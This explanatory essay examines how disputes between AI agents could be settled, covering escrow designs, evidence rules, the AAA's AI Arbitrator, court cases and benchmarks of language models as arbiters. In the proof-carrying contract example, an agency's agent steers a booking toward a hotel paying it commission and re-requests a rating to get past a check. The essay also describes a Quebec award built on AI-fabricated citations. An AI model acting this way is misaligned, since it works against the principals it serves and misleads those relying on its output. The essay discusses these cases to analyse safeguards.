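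The protocol links each step of a case to the one before it by hash, so a party can show that nobody has rewritten the record. It also requires every award in two formats, one for software to act on and one for people to read. These features would be useful whoever decides the case, though they wouldn't help an arbiter judge the quality of a logo.

Both documents are Internet-Drafts, the working papers of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Each is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. Drafts expire within six months unless their authors renew them, and Kotecha's was due to expire on 17 April 2026. Stone last updated his draft on 4 September, and its IETF page lists no publication stream or intended status as a published document. Both authors also have a commercial interest. Kotecha's company, Consulate, offers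 the first service built on his protocol.

Stone has become more cautious since his first version. In April, he aimed for the IETF's standards track and presented the parties' advance agreement to arbitrate as compliant with US arbitration law. The September version is only informational and recommends getting legal advice.

He also changed what happens when the arbitrators miss their deadline. Under the April draft, the buyer got an automatic refund, which has the same weakness as the expiry rule in ERC-8183. In the September text, he recommends holding the money and appointing a new panel, so that a dishonest buyer would gain nothing by knocking the arbitrators offline. But the table of default settings still lists the refund, so a developer who copied the table would bring the problem back.

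### A minimum grade of evidence

Even a well-written automated check needs reliable evidence. If the program relies only on the seller's message that a job is finished, a seller can get paid by lying. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose that the parties also agree on how good the evidence must be before payment.

Under RAILS, the parties first sign a description of the job, including the acceptance criteria, any prohibited actions and a minimum grade of evidence. While the agent works, the system collects and grades logs, receipts, test results and the agent's own reports. Several verifiers then examine the case. They may be programs, language models or people, and each must declare which evidence it relied on. Verdicts based on better evidence count for more, and no significant payment may rest on evidence below the agreed minimum.

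Suppose a contract for repairing a database fault requires test results from an independent server. The repair agent's claim that the fix works, however persuasive, would not be enough to release its fee. In the logo dispute, the minimum evidence requirement could call for dated working files instead of the designer's assurance that the work is original.

de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan call this guarantee "soundness" and stress that others can test it against the specification. An auditor who found a payment based on evidence below the minimum would have caught a breach. But the guarantee concerns the grade of the evidence and cannot ensure that the ruling is right. An independent server may truthfully report that every test passed when none of the tests touched the fault. Somebody still has to decide whether good evidence is evidence of the right thing, and for open-ended work RAILS uses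 language models and people as well as programs. de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan accept a model's opinion only as "one signal", because such models have known biases.

### A proof before every action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) take the rules-first view further than anyone else discussed here. In their system, an agent must supply a mathematical proof that an action respects the contract before carrying it out. The proof may be hard to find, but a small program can check it easily. If the system's assumptions hold, this makes breaching the formal terms impossible rather than merely punishable.

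In one example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros, allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate and requires hotels rated at least seven out of ten. The agency's agent tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Belvedere has no rating yet, so the system blocks the booking. A rating of five then comes back, which rules the hotel out. The agency's agent asks for another rating and gets the same five, because the system records the first answer. It later books a hotel rated eight. When it claims the 300-euro fee before the visa has arrived, the system refuses the claim. Once the family has the visa, the agency's agent can collect the fee without the family's approval, so the family cannot withhold money the agency has earned.

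Even this contract relies on an AI model to judge the one term that calls for taste. The model produces the ratings from a fixed prompt, and the contract treats its answer as true. Ciliberto and colleagues call the model the "expert" and include it because no formula can establish whether a hotel suits a family. The proof guarantees that the recorded rating is at least seven, but the family may still hate the hotel. Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect enforcement cannot fix an agreement that has the wrong terms.

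### Testing an objective check on ERC-8183

Sun and colleagues ran the most direct test of what a fixed check changes, using the ERC-8183 escrow on a local blockchain with four simple jobs. In each, the provider had to compute the hash of a document. Each job had exactly one right answer, so these jobs are about as objective as work can be.

The researchers tested each job in seven situations before the deadline. In some, the provider submitted the right hash but the evaluator rejected it or never replied. In others, the evaluator approved a wrong hash, or the submission did not match the job. Of the 28 submissions, 16 met the terms and 12 did not. They then compared three ways of deciding whether to pay.

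| How the contract decides | Nonconforming work paid | Conforming work paid |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever controls the evaluator's address approves or rejects | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| A program checks the hash, but only the evaluator's operator can start it | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 |
| The same program checks the hash, and the provider can start it | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 |

Without a check, an ERC-8183 contract pays whenever the right address approves. Adding a check stopped every wrong payment but didn't help honest providers, because an operator could still leave them unpaid by never starting it. Honest providers were all paid only when they could start the check themselves, so the right to start it matters as much as the check itself.

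The researchers built the bad approvals, the rejections and the silences into the test, so these numbers are not error rates. The result of 12 out of 12 shows that the contract permits payment for bad work, but not how often a real evaluator would approve such work. Similarly, the eight unpaid submissions show that the contract can leave conforming work unpaid, but not how often that would happen.

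In the 12 wrong payments, the escrow held the money, the authorised address approved the work and the contract paid, all as designed. Sun and colleagues conclude that sound steps can still end in a wrong payment if none of them ties payment to the quality of the work. An auditor may also be unable to find the mistake afterwards. ERC-8183 does not require the provider's reference to be derived from the file's contents, so good and bad work can leave identical records on the blockchain.

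The researchers found similar problems in a larger simulation of a task to sort a list of numbers. They tested all 364 possible lists of up to five entries drawn from three numbers, in 11,648 runs, and the pattern of results was the same for every list. The failures came from how checking was linked to payment. Even when the provider could start a check, conforming work still lacked a usable approval in five of 11 situations. The provider could start the check after a rejection or no response, but not after a defective approval, such as one that named the wrong task.

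Checking on the blockchain also costs more. An ordinary approval used 81,523 units of gas, the unit Ethereum uses to charge for computation. The hash check used about 3 to 21 times as much, depending largely on the document's length. The largest document was only 42 kilobytes, so checking a 200-kilobyte logo would probably cost considerably more, and checking a large dataset this way might be impractical.

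A strict check can also reject good work. Sun and colleagues gave eight AI models eight hashing tasks each. All 64 attempts produced the right hash, but nine of the final answers broke the required format, so a strict program would not have paid for them. Eight of the nine came from one small model. A more tolerant program that extracted the hash from the surrounding text recovered all nine without changing any of them.

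### The logo under fixed rules

A program could check the format, the 200-kilobyte limit and the five o'clock deadline in the shop's brief. It could also check that the file contains the shop's name and uses only the brand's two colours. It could only partly check originality, because an image search can find a close match but cannot prove that no match exists. An arbiter would still have to decide whether the design suits the brand.

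A dishonest designer could satisfy the checkable terms with little effort. SVG files store drawings as shapes that the shop can resize and edit, but they can also contain an ordinary picture. The designer could put a stolen image inside an SVG file and pass the format check. If the shop's agent had also banned embedded pictures, the designer could use automatic tracing software to turn the image into hundreds of untidy shapes. The file would pass again, but the image would still be stolen and would now be hard to edit.

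More checks would close some of these gaps, but each takes time to write and may exclude honest work. A beautiful logo of 201 kilobytes would fail, as would one that arrived a minute after five. A buyer who had meanwhile found a cheaper designer could use either failure as an excuse not to pay. A human arbiter would probably ignore a minute's delay that harmed nobody, but a program will do so only if the parties allowed for it in advance.

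The designer may also understand the checks much better than the shop, having sold thousands of logos to customers who each buy one. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates for common agreements. These would help inexperienced buyers, but any dishonest seller could also learn from a popular template which checks to beat.

### Why a narrower dispute still helps

Supporters of fixed rules can accept these limits and reply that a program does not have to settle the whole dispute to be useful. If the logo never arrives, the program can refund the shop at almost no cost, and no model or person needs to look at the case. If it does arrive, the program can check whether it was on time and in the right format, which leaves the arbiter to consider only whether the designer copied it or whether it suits the brand.

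The agents could also split the payment, releasing $30 of a $50 fee when the file passes the checks and leaving $20 to the arbiter's opinion of the design. A bad ruling on taste would then cost the designer $20 instead of $50. But a lazy designer could collect $30 for any file that passes, so the split makes sense only if the checks cover something the shop values.

Writing the criteria in advance can expose a disagreement before work begins. If the designer's agent refuses to accept a search for matching images as a criterion, the shop's agent can hire someone else before any money is in escrow. Even a good arbiter cannot give the shop that option once the work is done.

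This reply is convincing as long as passing a check settles only what the check tested. If delivering a valid SVG file on time also ended the shop's complaint about a stolen design, the shop would be worse off than with no checks. ADRP runs this risk because it closes a dispute when all the checks pass, unless the buyer has marked originality for human review beforehand. Even then, ADRP sends the question to human arbitrators only if the purchase is above $1,000, and otherwise to a panel of AI arbitrators.

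## The case for keeping a human arbitrator responsible

Many people in the arbitration business would not leave a ruling to a panel of AI arbitrators, which is what ADRP does for small purchases. They would let an AI model read the file, analyse it and draft the award, but they want a human arbitrator to edit the draft and take responsibility for the result. They expect losing parties to accept a ruling more readily from a person who has considered the case. That person may also catch the model's mistakes, and a court will have less reason to refuse to enforce the award.

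Many of them earn their living from human arbitration, so they have a commercial interest too. The arbitrator's responsibility is also limited. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) exclude arbitrators' liability. An arbitrator who signs a bad award risks embarrassment and perhaps future work, but will rarely have to compensate the loser.

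### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The best-known system of this kind is the American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s AI Arbitrator. It opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (AAA, 2025). Its parties are firms and people, not software agents. The AAA built it with McKinsey's AI division and trained it on more than 1,500 of its own construction awards.

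Suppose a flooring firm claims $20,000 from a builder for extra work. Both sides must agree to use the tool, either in their contract or after the dispute arises. Otherwise, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The flooring firm pays $2,500, which covers administration and the human arbitrator's fee, according to a lawyer's article on Mondaq. The builder has ten business days to respond and also pays $2,500 if it counterclaims. Both sides then upload their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.

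The AI summarises this material, and the parties check and correct the summaries. It then writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and the parties can comment on that too. If the AI has overlooked an email in which the builder approved the extra work, the flooring firm can point this out.

A human arbitrator, whom either party may reject, reads the summaries and the comments. According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the arbitrator edits the AI's summaries of the key issues and gives feedback on its analysis of them. The AI then drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, change or rewrite before issuing it.

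The parties never see the analysis of the key issues or the draft award, so they can correct the AI's reading of their evidence but not its reasoning. If the AI invents a precedent while drafting, the arbitrator is the only person who can notice before the award becomes binding. Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* explains that, under several sets of AAA rules, an arbitrator may correct clerical or computational slips once an award is issued but may not reconsider who should have won. The same article notes that the AAA's standards for AI require human judgement without stating what happens if an arbitrator fails to exercise it.

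The AAA itself considers the tool "not suitable", at least for now, for more complex or subjective disputes, according to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026). The tool would therefore be a poor fit for the argument over whether a logo suits a young clothing brand, even if the shop owner and the designer brought the dispute themselves.

### Claimed savings and actual awards

The AAA advertises that its tool cuts costs by 35% to 45% and delivers decisions 20% to 25% faster. However, the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both parties have to consent. Nobody appears to have reported a first award since.

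The AAA's page attributes the savings to "early results", while the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributes them to early testing, which fits better with the absence of awards by March. The figures also conflict with the AAA's separate estimate that a typical case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%. A cut of 20% to 25% would bring the time down only to between 45 and 60 days. Until the AAA publishes the number of cases and what it compared them with, both figures are best read as forecasts.

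The slow start doesn't show that the tool works badly. The lawyer on Mondaq, who mostly handles intellectual property cases, cannot recall one dispute in over twenty years in which both sides wanted to arbitrate. A party that benefits from delay has good reason to refuse. Agents could avoid this problem by agreeing on an arbitrator before the work starts, but the shop owner might then argue that she never authorised her agent to give up her right to go to court.

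### An award without a responsible arbitrator

A Quebec case shows the risk of an arbitrator using AI without checking its output. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard a claim that a health authority owed 1,225,000 Canadian dollars under a national agreement on clinics' pay. The authority replied that a 90-day deadline for raising disputes had passed, and in August 2025 Jeanniot agreed and dismissed the claim. The Quebec Superior Court annulled his award on 22 April 2026. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning.

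In his reasoning, Jeanniot cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. The article could not be found, and the other four did not exist. Three of the case numbers led to unrelated judgments. Because he had relied on no other legal authorities, the court concluded that he had delegated his decision and failed to review the result.

Sookman (2026), a lawyer who published translated extracts from the judgment, traces it to the old principle that a party has been heard only if the person who decides the case heard them. The judge added that people might lose trust in the justice system if they believed an opaque machine had made the decision.

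The first reason is weaker when both parties have chosen an AI arbiter. The Quebec parties expected Jeanniot to decide, whereas two agents that register a contract with Internet Court agree to have language models vote on it. The concern about public trust still applies, though perhaps less to a dispute over a $50 logo than to a claim worth over a million dollars. The judge also objected that computer programs follow fixed logic to a predetermined result. That objection fits a program that checks a file's size much better than a language model that interprets "reasonable maintenance".

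Jeanniot gave a different account, telling Global Arbitration Review that he wrote the award himself and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool for more authorities, which he did not check. If so, the AI may not have decided any of the dispute. The judge had to infer delegation from the false citations, and he accepted that an award might stand if its author had made only minor use of AI.

An arbitrator who let a model decide the whole case but checked every citation would probably escape notice. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect too much reliance on AI without obvious errors such as false citations. Courts can therefore punish careless delegation more easily than careful delegation, although the parties lose the arbitrator's own judgement either way.

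### Whether a court would enforce a machine's award

The Federal Arbitration Act, the main US statute on arbitration, dates from 1925 and does not specify whether an arbitrator must be human. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, says the Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, which could favour two parties who knowingly chose an AI arbiter. But she considers enforcement questionable if no person signs off on the award.

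If a court did treat an AI ruling as an award, the loser would have trouble overturning it. David Horton of the University of California, Davis, points out that courts can set aside awards only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Courts generally cannot examine the reasoning, and he doubts that an invented citation would be enough to overturn an award. These limits make sense if the arbitrator is usually competent, but they would also let a bad model's mistakes stand.

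In April 2025, in LaPaglia v. Valve, a man who had lost an arbitration against the games company Valve asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, claiming that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces both sides' arguments. LaPaglia argued that the award contained facts about the games industry that nobody had put in evidence. His lawyer's clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote one paragraph, and it answered that an AI probably had. Valve replied that ChatGPT's answer was his only purported evidence, and that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer for filing citations fabricated by AI.

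SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, from an arbitration centre in Silicon Valley, adds that the 29-page award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. The speed is suspicious but proves little, since a diligent person can write 29 pages in 15 days. In December 2025, the judge dismissed the case without ruling on the use of AI, because it did not meet the $75,000 minimum for that kind of federal lawsuit. Almost any dispute between agents would also fall below that minimum, although the loser could still try a state court.

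California has since passed its own law, SB 574, which the governor approved on 30 September 2026. It bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, according to the official digest on GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) page. The law will probably take effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version of the bill also required arbitrators to assume responsibility for all aspects of an award, according to the digest on CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) page. The final digest no longer mentions this duty, though GovBuddy's own summary still does.

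The law may hinder the AAA's compromise more than it hinders AI juries. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, read an earlier version of the law as keeping the AI Arbitrator out of arbitration based in California, and the Daily Journal expected the tool to become "virtually unusable". The AAA could answer that the tool's draft is not a decision, because the arbitrator is free to rewrite it. An AI jury has no human arbitrator to delegate anything, so it is unclear whether the ban covers it. Horton adds that federal arbitration law might override a state's outright ban on AI.

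Enforcing an award in another country mostly depends on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which national courts enforce foreign awards. Article I(2) covers awards "made by arbitrators" and by permanent arbitral bodies, but defines neither term. The drafters surely had institutions made up of people in mind, though an operator might argue that an AI jury is a permanent arbitral body. Under Article V(2)(b), a court can also refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. The law firm Akin Gump thinks that having a human issue the final award may make a challenge under Article I(2) less likely to succeed, but may not rule it out. Because public policy varies, the firm advises parties to check the law on AI in each country where they might seek enforcement.

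Mayer Brown cites Article 1450 of the French Code of Civil Procedure, under which only a natural person may serve as an arbitrator. The firm adds that a French court could annul an award that an arbitrator signed but an AI decided.

The EU regulates such systems without banning them. Its AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority to interpret facts and apply the law, or if it is meant "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Providers of high-risk systems must meet standards for data, accuracy and transparency, while the organisations that use them must keep logs and carry out the provider's measures for human oversight. An amending law moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act classes by their use, including those for dispute resolution, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into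 Force* (2026). The Act's definition clearly fits a tool like the AAA's, but it is less clear whether it covers five language models that vote on who gets the money in an escrow.

### What an award adds when the parties are agents

If a smart contract already holds the disputed money, it can pay the winner without a court, so enforceability hardly matters for that sum. But suppose a shop puts $50 in escrow for a logo that turns out to be copied, and prints it on $3,000 worth of packaging before the real artist complains. To recover more than the $50, the shop owner needs an award that a court will enforce, and she needs to know whom to enforce it against.

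Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and David Fischer, chief executive of Integra Ledger, address this second need in a paper on the legal foundations of agent commerce, which the AAA summarises in *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*. McCormack and Fischer argue that no single technical or legal mechanism can make agent commerce trustworthy, and propose several layers to establish who is behind an agent, what authority it had, what it agreed to and who is accountable. If the designer is known only by a wallet address, even a perfect award from a famous judge won't get the packaging paid for.

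This is a good argument for recording identities before a deal, but it doesn't settle who should decide the dispute. An AI arbiter would benefit just as much from knowing the principals' names and the limits of each agent's authority. The AAA also stands to gain, since a market with identifiable parties and enforceable claims would bring it more cases.

Circle, which issues USDC, has proposed using both AI and human arbitrators to settle disputes involving AI agents. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined the plan in an interview published on 17 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). If a person or an agent hired another agent and disputed its work, AI jurors or arbitrators would assess the case alongside human arbitrators before a decision on payment. The system would run on Arc, Circle's blockchain, and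 Allaire did not describe it as available yet.

The proposal leaves open how people and models would divide the work. If a person had to approve every ruling, Circle would need many arbitrators unless disputes were rare. If people heard only appeals, AI alone would make most rulings, and the system would resemble Internet Court with a human appeals panel. Both arrangements fit the phrase "alongside human arbitrators", but only the first would satisfy someone who wants a person to be responsible for each award.

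### The price of a person

Human arbitrators cost far more than most agent disputes are worth. The AAA's $2,500 fee is an eighth of the flooring firm's claim but 50 times the price of the logo. At $300 an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, one minute of a reviewer's time costs $5, or a tenth of the logo's price. The average x402 payment, 26 cents, would cover about three seconds of review.

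An AAA award can allocate the costs of the arbitration, so the winner may get the fee back. This helps a claimant who is sure of winning and knows who the other side is, but it doesn't make the process cheaper, and few people would risk $2,500 over $50 however strong their case.

A more convincing reply is that small disputes don't need the same procedure as large ones. People could decide cases worth several thousand dollars or more, where the fee is affordable and an enforceable award is most useful, while programs and AI models decide the rest. ADRP already divides cases this way, but its threshold of $1,000 would be too low at the AAA's current price. A platform could also have people check only some of the small rulings, if it had a good way to choose which ones.

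Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, a post published by Georgetown Law, worries that giving valuable cases careful human deliberation and the rest AI-driven procedures would create two classes of justice. The concern is fair, because $50 may matter more to a small designer than $20,000 does to a large builder. But without the AI procedure, the designer would usually get no ruling at all. The concern is stronger if a company uses cheap AI rulings to replace human review that its customers already have.

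### Whether the reviewer really reviews

Human responsibility achieves little if the arbitrator merely approves what the AI has written. Gorer cites behavioural research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and fears that arbitrators could become mere reviewers of drafts. Omer Er, a lawyer interviewed in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), wants the human to be an active editor rather than a "passive endorser".

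The AAA's process partly protects against this. The arbitrator edits the summaries of the issues before the AI drafts anything, and can compare the AI's account with the parties' corrections. If a flooring firm complains about a missing email, the arbitrator has a specific reason to open the file. But the arbitrator still learns about the case largely from the AI's summaries, and nobody outside the AAA sees how much of the AI's draft ends up in the award. The lawyer on Mondaq complains that the AAA has given no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the award.

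There is little direct evidence on how arbitrators behave. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a survey with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who did not. Regular users may have learned where it was reliable, may have stopped checking it, or may have used it more because they trusted it from the start. The survey measured trust, so it cannot show how often anyone accepts a wrong draft. The Quebec case is more direct evidence, since Jeanniot admitted that he had relied on the tool without verifying its references, but it concerns only one arbitrator.

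The AAA could test at modest cost whether arbitrators catch errors in draft awards. It could give trained arbitrators a set of drafts, some with a deliberate mistake such as a misread deadline or an invented case, and count how many mistakes they find. It does not appear to have published such a test, or the share of drafts that its arbitrators change. That share would be hard to interpret by itself, because an arbitrator might leave a draft unchanged because it was good or because they had not read it closely.

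The AAA could also ask arbitrators to write down a provisional decision before they open the AI's draft. If the two differed, the arbitrator would have to work out why. This would probably make it harder to accept the draft uncritically. But the arbitrator would first have to read the evidence properly, and much of the promised saving may depend on avoiding that work.

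## Do AI rulings match the rulings people would give?

Counting an arbiter's mistakes requires some idea of the correct ruling. Occasionally a later fact settles the question, such as a designer admitting to copying a logo. Rulings on the hashing jobs that Sun, Xiong and colleagues ran on the ERC-8183 escrow were even easier to check, because a program could recompute the one right answer.

No fact can settle whether a logo "suits a young clothing brand", so a tester could show a panel of people the logo and the brief and treat the majority's view as correct. This is reasonable if the parties wanted an ordinary person's opinion, although a different panel might vote the other way.

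A lawyer would more likely ask whether the ruling is a defensible reading of the contract. Two arbiters could disagree about whether six hours offline on a Monday was "reasonable maintenance" and both give good reasons. By this standard, a model can disagree with a human panel without being wrong. It can also reach the same ruling as the panel through bad reasoning, for instance by ordering a refund because it misread the deadline.

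Most of the available tests measure agreement with human decisions, which researchers usually call accuracy. The usefulness of that figure depends on how good the human decisions were.

### Disputed bets on Polymarket

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked AI models to settle disputed bets on Polymarket, a large prediction market, and compared the answers with the official outcomes. Their test is close to what Hall proposes for prediction markets.

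Polymarket relies on UMA, a blockchain protocol, to establish what happened. After an event, somebody proposes an outcome and deposits a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, that outcome becomes final. Anyone who objects must also stake money, and the question can then go to a vote of UMA's token holders, in which larger holdings count for more. Of the 140,582 markets that Wen and colleagues retrieved in October 2025, only 558 (about 0.4%) had a dispute.

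One dispute concerned a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Trading volume exceeded $200 million. Zelensky wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit. Some traders called this a suit, while others pointed out that he had no tie and that the jacket and trousers did not match. People proposed both "Yes" and "No", others disputed both, and the final decision was "No". Traders complained that a few large holders controlled the vote and had interpreted "suit" to their own advantage. Hart Lambur, UMA's co-founder, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

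For the main test, Wen and colleagues kept the 259 disputed markets that had reached a final outcome. Five models with web search each ruled on every market three times, and the researchers took each model's majority answer.

| Model | Markets where it agreed with the official outcome (of 259) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 | 89.58% |
| Qwen Max | 231 | 89.19% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 228 | 88.03% |
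| GPT-4o | 203 | 78.38% |
| gpt-4o-search-preview | 185 | 71.43% |

Only four markets separate the top three models, which is too few to rank them. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones might do better. Wen and colleagues conclude that models could assist UMA's voters but don't propose replacing them.

Even this modest conclusion needs some caution, because Wen and colleagues do not report how many markets ended in "Yes" and how many in "No". They write that the weakest model still beat chance by a wide margin, but if 185 of the 259 had ended in "No", a program that always answered "No" would have matched gpt-4o-search-preview exactly.

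The models may also have seen the answers. They were prompted to use only information from before UMA's decision, but there is no sign that anything stopped them from opening a later article reporting the outcome. The version of GPT-4o built for web search scored lowest, so if later articles revealed the outcomes, that model made little use of them. Testing the models on markets that were still open would remove this doubt.

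The official outcomes may also be flawed. Token holders may have bet on the markets they judge, as Hall complains, and a model that answered "Yes" about the suit would count as wrong even though many traders would have agreed with it. Some of the 259 markets, presumably easier ones, may never have reached a vote. The typical sequence that Wen and colleagues describe is a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution, which would also fit a case where nobody challenged the second proposal.

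An easy improvement would be to have people re-examine the 27 markets on which DeepSeek V3.1 disagreed with the official outcome. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares a judging system called JEV with OpenAI's GPT-6, includes a similar check. Where either system disagreed with a benchmark's label, people decided which was right. In two comparisons, their decisions favoured GPT-6 over JEV by 1.7 and 3.3 percentage points more than the original labels had. These shifts are small but larger than the gap between the top three models on Polymarket.

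Sport, politics and cryptocurrency account for more than two thirds of Polymarket's disputes. Most of these questions can be answered from the news, and few require an opinion on whether somebody did a job well. The high agreement is therefore encouraging for an arbiter that must establish facts, such as whether a service went offline, but it is little evidence that an arbiter could judge the quality of work such as a logo.

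Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. They mixed 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Claude was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o 40%. The researchers infer that disputes arise mainly from messy events and conflicting reports, not from the wording of the rules. If that also holds for contracts between agents, having a model check the terms before signing would give little warning of disputes.

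### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa is a common measure of how far two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. If p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose two reviewers assess 100 logos and agree on 88. If each approves half the logos, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.76. If each approves 90, they would agree on 82 by chance, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.33. Claude's 88% on Polymarket could correspond to either value, depending on how the outcomes were split.

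A low kappa can also be misleading. When nearly every case belongs in the same category, two careful reviewers can agree almost perfectly and still get a low score, because the agreement expected by chance is already so high. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study in which reviewers labelled software, gives this as its reason for reporting another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, alongside kappa.

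In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) used kappa on questions that have no verifiable answer. They had language models play the parties and the mediator in 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. Three groups of three legal experts then each rated 50 of the simulated cases on a five-point scale. One group rated how satisfied the parties were, another how far they had reached a consensus, and the third how likely they were to end up in court. Three models rated the same cases.

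| What they rated | Kappa between experts | Kappa between a model and the experts' majority |
|---|---|---|
| Parties' satisfaction | 0.344 | 0.229 to 0.358 |
| Consensus | 0.529 | 0.519 to 0.541 |
| Risk of litigation | 0.613 | 0.672 to 0.704 |

The models' scores are about as high as the experts', but the two columns measure different things. The expert figure is the average agreement between pairs of individuals, while each model was compared with the majority view of three people. A majority view is usually easier to agree with because it smooths out individual quirks. A fair comparison would measure a model and a fourth expert against the same majority.

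The low figure for satisfaction matters more for disputes between agents. Trained lawyers who had read the same transcript often disagreed about how content the parties were, so no arbiter could agree closely with all of them. A model's low score could therefore mean that it judged badly or that the question has no settled answer. Repeating the test with a better model would not show which explanation is right, but a clearer scale might, as might a panel large enough to show which cases really divide people.

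The models agreed with one another about satisfaction more than they agreed with the experts, with kappas between 0.409 and 0.557. They may therefore apply a similar standard for what a satisfied party sounds like, one that differs from the experts' standard. The parties were simulated, so nobody could ask them whether they were satisfied. Satisfaction is a matter of opinion, like the quality of a logo, but Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate work that one party had delivered to another.

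### Disputes between buyers and sellers

*CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an escrow dispute. It collects 6,000 real disputes from an online marketplace where panels of 17 volunteer jurors decide between buyer and seller. A case contains the chat history and an average of 14 pictures. In one, a buyer complained as soon as a vacuum cleaner arrived that it would not charge, and sent a video showing the battery at 2% and a flashing light. The seller had a video from before the sale showing it charging normally. The jury found for the buyer because the marketplace's conventions favour a buyer who reports a fault immediately on receipt.

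The researchers tested 14 models on 2,005 of these cases. Sellers had won 1,258 of them, so a program that always found for the seller would agree with the jury 62.7% of the time. The best single model, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed 63.5% of the time, and 12 of the others did worse than the program. Models that could look at the pictures did slightly worse on average than models that read only the text.

The overall figure hides a strong lean towards buyers, which the averages that Sun, Liu and colleagues report make it possible to calculate.

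| Arbiter | Agreement with the jury | Where the buyer had won | Where the seller had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always find for the seller | 62.7% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 63.4% | about 90% | about 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | about 81% | about 53% |
| CyberJurors | 72.9% | about 58% | about 81% |

GPT-5.2-Chat agreed with the jury in most of the cases that buyers won, but it ruled against about half of the sellers the jury had favored. Its rulings partly reflected the evidence, since it found for buyers far more often when the jury had done so.

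CyberJurors, the researchers' own system, runs 17 copies of a small Gemini model with different personas. Each copy examines the evidence piece by piece, and the copies discuss the case with guidance from past verdicts. The system's rate of agreement with the real juries was 9.4 percentage points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, but much of this gain came from finding for sellers more often. If buyers' and sellers' cases count equally, CyberJurors gets about 70% right, compared with 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69% for GPT-5.2-Chat. It had learned the habits of this marketplace, so its advantage may not carry over to others.

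The jurors were not unanimous either. In 9.1% of the cases the vote was nine to eight, so one changed vote would have reversed the verdict treated as correct. Fourteen jurors who shared their records had voted with the final verdict 80.3% of the time on average. Each juror's own vote counted towards the verdict, which raises this figure, and it covers all the cases the researchers collected, not only the test cases. It is still a better target for a single arbiter than 100%, and CyberJurors fell about seven points short of it.

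Agents mostly buy digital goods and services, and sellers won 75.9% of the disputes in that category. Jurors also disagreed less about these disputes than about most others. Sun, Liu and colleagues attribute this to marketplaces often refusing returns of virtual goods by default. Two agents that had never agreed to such a rule might reasonably expect a different result in a case it decided. A model that matched the jury perfectly would then be wrong about their contract.

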